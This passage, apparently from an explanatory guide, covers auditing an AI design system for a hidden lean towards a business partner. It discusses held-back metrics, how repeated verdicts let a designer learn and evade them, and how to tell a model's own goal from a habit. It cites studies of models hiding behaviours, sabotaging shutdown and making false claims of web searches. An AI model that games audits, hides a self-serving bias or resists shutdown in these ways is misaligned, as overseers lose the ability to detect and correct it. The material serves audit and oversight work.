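The new scores also put a ceiling on the share of harmful content. If every harmful item scores at least α, then

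harmful share ≤ average score / α.

Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with an invented catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful ones, each harmful item in two versions. The versions score 0.95 and 0.15, 0.85 and 0.10, and 0.90 and 0.12. The regulator's limit is 0.20. With the original scores, α is 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.20/0.10 = 2.0, which is worthless because a share cannot exceed 1. With the highest score in each class, α is 0.85 and the ceiling is 0.20/0.85 = 0.235. The average score in each class gives a ceiling of 0.421. A simulated platform that maximised its own benefit within the limit showed only harmful content under the original scores, and 7.4% harmful content under the new ones.

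For the bolts, the auditor should put all part numbers whose sales earn the partner money in one class and count each of them as the partner's, in the engineers' brackets as well as the AI system's. The same approach works for copies of a software library under different names. It doesn't work for aluminium and steel, because they are different choices, not versions of the same one.

The classes can be wrong. If the auditor puts a competitor's bolt in the partner's class, the count will be too high. If a part that pays the partner is missing from the class, the designer can use it any number of times without raising the count. Burnat and Davidson warn that a low average error rate is no protection, because a platform can concentrate on the few items that the auditor misclassified. They recommend checking every item in the classes that matter, which is feasible for a parts catalogue but not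 for everything on a social network. Their guarantee excludes new versions that the published rules don't cover, so the auditor must recheck the classes whenever the catalogue changes.

### Held-back metrics

A *held-back metric* is a measurement that the auditor uses but does not disclose to the designer. The designer cannot deliberately keep it balanced, so it can reveal a bias that the disclosed metrics miss.

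In the spending example, the AI system shifts the leftover by 0.2 of its standard deviations. If a held-back metric has a correlation of ρ with the leftover, its average shifts by 0.2ρ standard deviations, and the auditor needs about 390/ρ² brackets on each side. That is 1,570 brackets for a correlation of 0.5 and about 9,800 for a correlation of 0.2. A good held-back metric therefore predicts what the known metrics don't. A second way of measuring plate thickness would be nearly useless, but the average price of the small parts might work well.

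The baseline figures need the same protection, because an AI system that knows that the engineers use the partner's bolts in 30% of brackets can aim for 30%. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for an auditor who checks whether a company's answers are fair and whether they are plausible for an honest system. A company that knows which answers the auditor considers plausible can always choose a set that passes both checks.

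In the experiments, companies could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups of people when the auditor's examples were secret. Increasing the auditor's private set from 100 to 5,000 examples reduced the gap a company could hide to almost nothing in only one of the four test cases, recognising smiles in photographs. Recognising a smile is easy, so unmanipulated models mostly give the same answers and a manipulated answer stands out. Bracket design is more like the harder tasks, because many different brackets are plausible.

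Keeping metrics secret also has a drawback for honest designers. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, an economic analysis of pay schemes, finds that keeping people uncertain about which task will earn more reduces gaming but exposes them to more risk. An auditor can lessen this drawback by publishing the principle, such as "no unexplained lean towards the developer's partners", and keeping only the measurements secret. To show that nobody chose the metrics after seeing the results, the auditor can give the developer a cryptographic hash of the written plan beforehand and reveal the plan later. The plan should include random text so that nobody can guess its contents and check the guess against the hash.

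### Why a secret metric wears out

Each verdict gives the designer a little information about what the auditor measures. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied the same problem in test data that analysts reuse. In one simulation, they assigned labels at random, so no program could predict them correctly more than half the time. They then chose 500 of 10,000 variables partly by checking them against the test data, and the resulting program seemed to be right more than 63% of the time on that data.

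Their mathematics also applies to an auditor who draws held-back metrics at random from a large pool. Suppose that any strategy the designer fixes in advance has at most a probability β of escaping detection. After k verdicts of "pass" or "fail", there are 2ᵏ possible histories, and the designer could follow a different strategy after each one. The probability that it escapes is then at most

2ᵏ × β.

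If β is 0.001, the limit is 3.2% after five verdicts. After ten, it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. These limits assume the worst case, and a real designer would probably learn more slowly. But a single detailed report can reveal much more than a verdict, and if it gives the tilt as one of 100 possible values, it multiplies the limit by up to 100.

The auditor can limit what the developer learns about the held-back metrics by reporting only "pass" or "fail" and replacing the metrics after the first failure. Ten audits then have only 11 possible outcomes: no failure, or a first failure at one of the ten. The limit falls from 1,024β to 11β, or 1.1%. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a method that can answer many questions about the same data as long as few of the answers are failures.

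A manufacturer that finds a tilt will usually want the developer to fix it, which means revealing the metric. The metric then joins the list of known metrics, but it still raises R². If it raises R² from 0.75 to 0.91, the largest lean the AI system can achieve without moving the known metrics falls from 20 cents to 12.

### New measurements of old designs

The auditor can also apply metrics that did not exist when the AI system designed the brackets. The system might guess some of them, but it can't change a bracket it has already delivered. The auditor can use better software as it becomes available and test new suspicions about who might gain from a bias.

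Williams and colleagues similarly checked several earlier OpenAI models for the same 20 categories of misbehaviour, including some that nobody had tracked at the time. The false web searches had begun with GPT-5.1. The researchers' automated audit found the problem in simulated conversations for that model, so the same audit would have revealed it before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

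For brackets, a useful archive contains:

- every design that the AI system produced, including those that reviewers rejected;
- the brief, parts catalogue, prices and instructions for each design;
- the version of the AI system and the date;
- the engineers' designs for the same briefs.

The manufacturer should store a digest of each batch with someone outside the company, so that nobody can replace a file unnoticed. It should also keep part of the archive unsearched, so that the auditor can use it to confirm new findings.

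Retrospective measurement can show which of the brackets already on customers' walls to inspect, though it comes too late to prevent their installation. A developer also has less reason to rely on a gap in today's metrics if it knows that its old work will be tested in new ways.

### What remains out of reach

An auditor can't detect a lean in a property unrelated to anything they measure. If R² is zero, the designer can keep every known metric level without giving anything up, however long the list is. An archive gives the auditor more time to find such a property, but they may still miss it.

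Rare conditions are a separate problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. If the AI system biases only one order in 5,000, a random audit of 400 brackets has about an 8% chance of including such an order, and a single bracket could not reveal the bias anyway. Across the whole portfolio, the bias is too diluted to detect unless the auditor knows which orders to sample more heavily.

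In principle, a designer could also use cryptography to build patterns that no efficient test can distinguish from chance without a secret key. A manufacturer facing such a designer would have to limit the designer's choices, for instance by picking at random among acceptable designs.

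## Explaining a confirmed difference and acting on it

Suppose the auditor has confirmed on new brackets that the AI system uses aluminium three percentage points more often than the engineers do. Chance is now an unlikely explanation, but at least seven others remain.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system is more skilled with one material | Its steel brackets fail more often or cost more than they should | Its brackets are equally good in both materials |
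| One option is more popular in the training data | Models from unrelated companies also lean towards the better-known option | The lean favours an obscure option |
| The wording of the briefs | The lean changes when someone rewords the briefs but keeps the requirements | The lean survives several rewordings |
| Reviewers approve some kinds of design more readily | The lean appears only among approved brackets | Submitted brackets show the same lean |
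| The baseline has a lean | The difference disappears against engineers from another company | Several unrelated baselines give the same result |
| The developer's commercial interest | The lean favours the developer's partners in many products, and unaffiliated models don't share it | Unaffiliated models lean just as far |
| A goal of the model's own | The lean changes when the brief changes who benefits | The lean stays the same whoever benefits |

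Several of these can be true at once, each accounting for part of the three points.

### When reviewers create the difference

Suppose the AI system and the engineers each submit 500 aluminium and 500 steel brackets, all of which meet the acceptance criteria. Reviewers approve 90% of the engineers' brackets in either material. They approve 90% of the AI system's aluminium brackets but only 80% of its steel ones, perhaps because they distrust its welds.

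| Designer | Aluminium approved | Steel approved | Aluminium share of approved brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 450 | 450 | 50% |
| AI system | 450 | 400 | 52.9% |

An auditor who measures only approved brackets will find a tilt of about three points, although the two sets of submissions were identical in material. If s is the share of aluminium among the submissions, and r₁ and r₂ are the approval rates for aluminium and steel, then

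approved aluminium / approved steel = s / (1 − s) × r₁ / r₂.

Review affects the aluminium share only through the ratio of the two materials' approval rates. If reviewers approved 45% of the AI system's brackets in each material, its aluminium share would still be 50%. But a reviewer who marks every AI bracket down by the same amount can shift that share if steel brackets tend to be closer to the pass mark.

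Real approval rates vary enough to produce large differences. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) found that projects merged 61% of GitHub Copilot's documentation changes and 27% of its performance improvements. For Codex, the rates were 92% and 68%. If both agents had submitted equal numbers of each kind, documentation would make up 69% of Copilot's merged changes and 57.5% of Codex's. However, Copilot's 27% comes from only 44 changes, and the maintainers may have had good reasons for the rejections.

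Approval can also skew finer measurements of the code. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 attempts by coding agents to make software faster. Deletions typically made up 26% of the changed lines in merged attempts and 15% in rejected ones, so studying only merged code would overestimate agents' tendency to remove code. The difference was clear in projects that accepted some agent changes and rejected others, but not in those that rarely accepted any.

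Who submits a change also matters. In five projects that Qi and colleagues studied more closely, someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' changes and 53% of people's. In one of these projects, an agent proposed deleting two lines of code, received no approval and closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed the same deletion, got a colleague's approval and merged it within 14 minutes. This is a single case, but *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) also found that the submitter's characteristics were the main predictor of whether a project merged a change.

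Experiments can separate the effect of a name from the quality of the work. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code under randomly assigned labels. The engineers rated code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when the label named a senior author instead of a junior one. Saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. That result may depend on the reviewers using AI too, as almost all of these engineers did when writing code. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese company where reviewers who did not use AI penalised colleagues who did. The label also described a person who used AI as a tool, so the result may not apply to work that an AI system submits by itself.

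Replacing the reviewers with AI models would not solve the problem. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that AI judges had a 25.8-percentage-point preference for literary passages labelled as human work. The manufacturer can test for this kind of bias by showing reviewers the same brackets with the designers' names swapped at random.

### Wording, popularity and skill

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) directly tested several possible causes of bias in how language models choose among online tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They assembled 10 groups of five tools and, for each group, wrote 100 requests that any tool in the group could answer. They gave each request five times to each of seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, rotating the list of tools so that every tool came first once.

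For a group of K tools, where pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i, they calculated

bias = ½ Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|.

Uneven selection can be measured as the share of choices that would have to change to make the split even. With five tools, this share can range from 0 to 0.8. The models' averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for tools and from 0.17 to 0.50 for positions in the list. Position affected choices more when a model did not clearly favour one tool. Like the Gini index, this measure does not show which tools or positions were favoured.

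The wording of tool descriptions had a large effect on the models' choices. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, about 34% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices moved to a different tool. The two tools traded places in popularity in some groups, but little changed in others. Models generally preferred tools whose descriptions resembled the request, but this resemblance and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation in how often a model chose each tool.

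The researchers tested the effect of popularity by further training a small Qwen model on 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one tool. The model's use of that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and to 12.8% by the end. So repeated exposure can create a preference, but the model still used the tool less often than the 20% expected from an even split.

Popularity may also be too simple an explanation for some preferences. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* included five projects that need high performance, which makes Python a poor choice. Python was still the most common language in 23 of 40 combinations of model and project. The researchers point out that Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub until 2024, so a balanced sample of public code should not produce such a strong preference. They suspect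 that model developers favour Python when choosing training data or adjusting the model afterwards, but companies rarely disclose enough to check this.

The AI system's skill with each material is easier to test. The auditor can give the system the same briefs twice, once requiring aluminium and once requiring steel, and compare the brackets' pass rates, weights and costs. If its steel brackets are worse, its preference for aluminium may be sensible.

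### A lean that nobody planned

A preference can also be a side effect of training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 66.7% of the mentions of the word but only 2.5% of all responses. OpenAI would have expected a general internet trend to spread the word fairly evenly.

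OpenAI then compared training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that mentioned neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the responses with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The mentions had also spread to responses produced without that personality.

An outside auditor can check whether a bias is concentrated in one type of brief or one version of the AI system. But only the developer can examine the training rewards, so the auditor needs its cooperation for that step.

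### Why a tilt does not establish intent

The size and certainty of a tilt do not help choose among explanations that predict the same tilt. Let G be the explanation that the AI system has a goal of helping the partner, and H the explanation that it has a harmless habit. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | data) / P(H | data) = P(G) / P(H) × P(data | G) / P(data | H).

If both explanations predict the data equally well, the last fraction is 1, and more brackets will not change the odds between them. The auditor needs observations that the two explanations predict differently.

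Evidence of the developer's intent could come from training records, internal messages and earlier versions of the AI system. It would be suspicious if a bias towards the partner's bolts first appeared after the companies signed their contract. If the bias was already there years earlier, the contract can't have caused it.

A model's own goal is harder to establish. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the same behaviour can come from unclear instructions, role-play, a habit that training rewarded or a real goal. In one experiment they cite, models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. A later investigation attributed much of this apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming for describing models as if they had beliefs and desires when the findings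 don't justify it.

One useful test is to change who benefits. In a random half of the matched briefs, the auditor could mention that the partner has sold its bolt business to a rival. If the AI system then stops favouring those bolts, the partner's profit may have influenced the system's choices. The auditor should mention a similar sale by an unrelated bolt company in some of the other briefs, in case the system treats any change of ownership as a supply risk.

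The auditor can also look for contradictions. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the AI system claims to believe. For example, an AI system might recommend steel for seaside brackets but keep designing them in aluminium. However, ordinary inconsistency is common. In the study of programming languages, a model's most-used language differed from its top recommendation in 33 of 40 cases. Contradictions are more informative if they consistently benefit the same company.

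Finally, specialists can investigate the model itself. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent try to uncover them. The agent's success depended heavily on how the models were trained, and the behaviours were harder to find in models better trained not to confess them. Failing to find a hidden goal is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

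### Correcting a tilt before explaining it

A manufacturer can act before knowing whether the difference was intended. If the aluminium alloy corrodes in sea air, a seaside pump is at risk whether or not the choice of material was deliberate. Requiring proof of intent would favour whoever hides it best, and an investigation could take months, during which the AI system would design thousands more brackets.

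The right lasting remedy depends on the cause. Requiring more steel will produce worse brackets if the AI system is bad at designing in steel, and retraining the system will not remove a difference that reviewers caused. A manufacturer can therefore limit the harm immediately with a cheap measure, then look for the cause before paying for an expensive one.

### Responses, from cheapest to most expensive

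The easiest response is to add a line to the brief that specifies the property, but this removes the designer's freedom to make an exception when the rule suits a bracket badly. The line should name the choice, such as "use steel within one kilometre of the sea". General instructions to be fair had little effect in tests by Zhang and colleagues, and listing the alternatives did not reliably reduce the bias in tests by Catal and colleagues. The manufacturer can check whether the line works by adding it to a random half of the briefs and comparing the results. The comparison should include properties that the brief still leaves open, because the bias may move to one of them.

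If both materials are suitable, the manufacturer can choose between them at random. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could handle each request, and then a program picked one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average of tool bias and position bias fell from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test, 99.6% of the tools on the small model's lists were suitable, but the small model missed 11% of the suitable tools. One weather tool remained underused after the change, possibly because GPT-4.1 mini had trouble using it.

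For the brackets, the manufacturer should pick the material at random first and then order a bracket in it. Choosing at random among several brackets that the AI system designed freely would not help, because if 53% of its designs are aluminium, then on average 53% of the random picks will be too. The main drawbacks are that someone must decide which materials are suitable for each brief, and that any good reason the AI system had for its choice is lost. With equal odds and 1,000 brackets, the aluminium share should be between about 47% and 53%. The manufacturer should also check that pass rates and costs have not got worse.

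Dividing the work among several designers costs more because it requires extra contracts, software and reviewer training. The overall tilt becomes the average of the designers' tilts, weighted by their shares of the work. If half the briefs go to a designer with no tilt, a three-point tilt falls to 1.5 points. If the other designer tilts two points the same way, it falls only to 2.5. Shared tilts are a real concern with AI systems, because Blankenstein and colleagues found that models from five companies tended to favour the same tools. Assigning the briefs at random makes the effect easy to measure, since each designer then serves as a baseline for the others.

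Retraining usually requires the developer's help and may take a long time. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. As a temporary fix, OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins. Replacing the designer may be faster, but the new one could have a larger tilt, so the manufacturer should audit it before switching. In either case, checking the result requires another full-size audit, including some held-back metrics.

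These measures don't change the brackets already on customers' walls. Of 10,000 delivered brackets, about 5,300 are aluminium, and nobody can tell which 300 of them would otherwise have been steel. If the alloy is dangerous, the manufacturer has to consider all 5,300. Inspecting them all at $100 a visit would cost $530,000. If only 1,000 are near the sea, inspecting those first would cost $100,000. Inspectors can then visit a random 300 of the remaining aluminium brackets to check that this is enough. If none of the 300 has corroded, the share of the remaining brackets that have corroded is probably below 1%.

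Earlier approval is not a good reason to skip such checks. When Qi and colleagues retested 30 merged performance improvements, nine gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen changed what the program did in ways their descriptions did not mention.

### Choosing a response

In the table below, a tilt is "small" if its whole 95% interval lies within the range that the manufacturer decided before the audit to ignore. "Serious" consequences include injuries, security failures and losses that the manufacturer could not easily reverse.

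| Certainty | Size of tilt | Consequences | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet confirmed | Any | Minor | Test it on new designs before changing anything |
| Not yet confirmed | Any | Serious | Write the safer option into new briefs while testing |
| Confirmed | Small | Minor | Record it and keep monitoring |
| Confirmed | Small | Serious | Write the safer option into the brief and inspect the designs most at risk |
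| Confirmed | Not small | Minor | Write the property into the brief or choose at random |
| Confirmed | Not small | Serious | Write the safer option into the brief, inspect designs in use, and move risky work to another designer until the cause is known |
| Confirmed, with separate evidence of intent | Any | Any | Restrict the designer's choices, audit its other properties and prepare to replace it |
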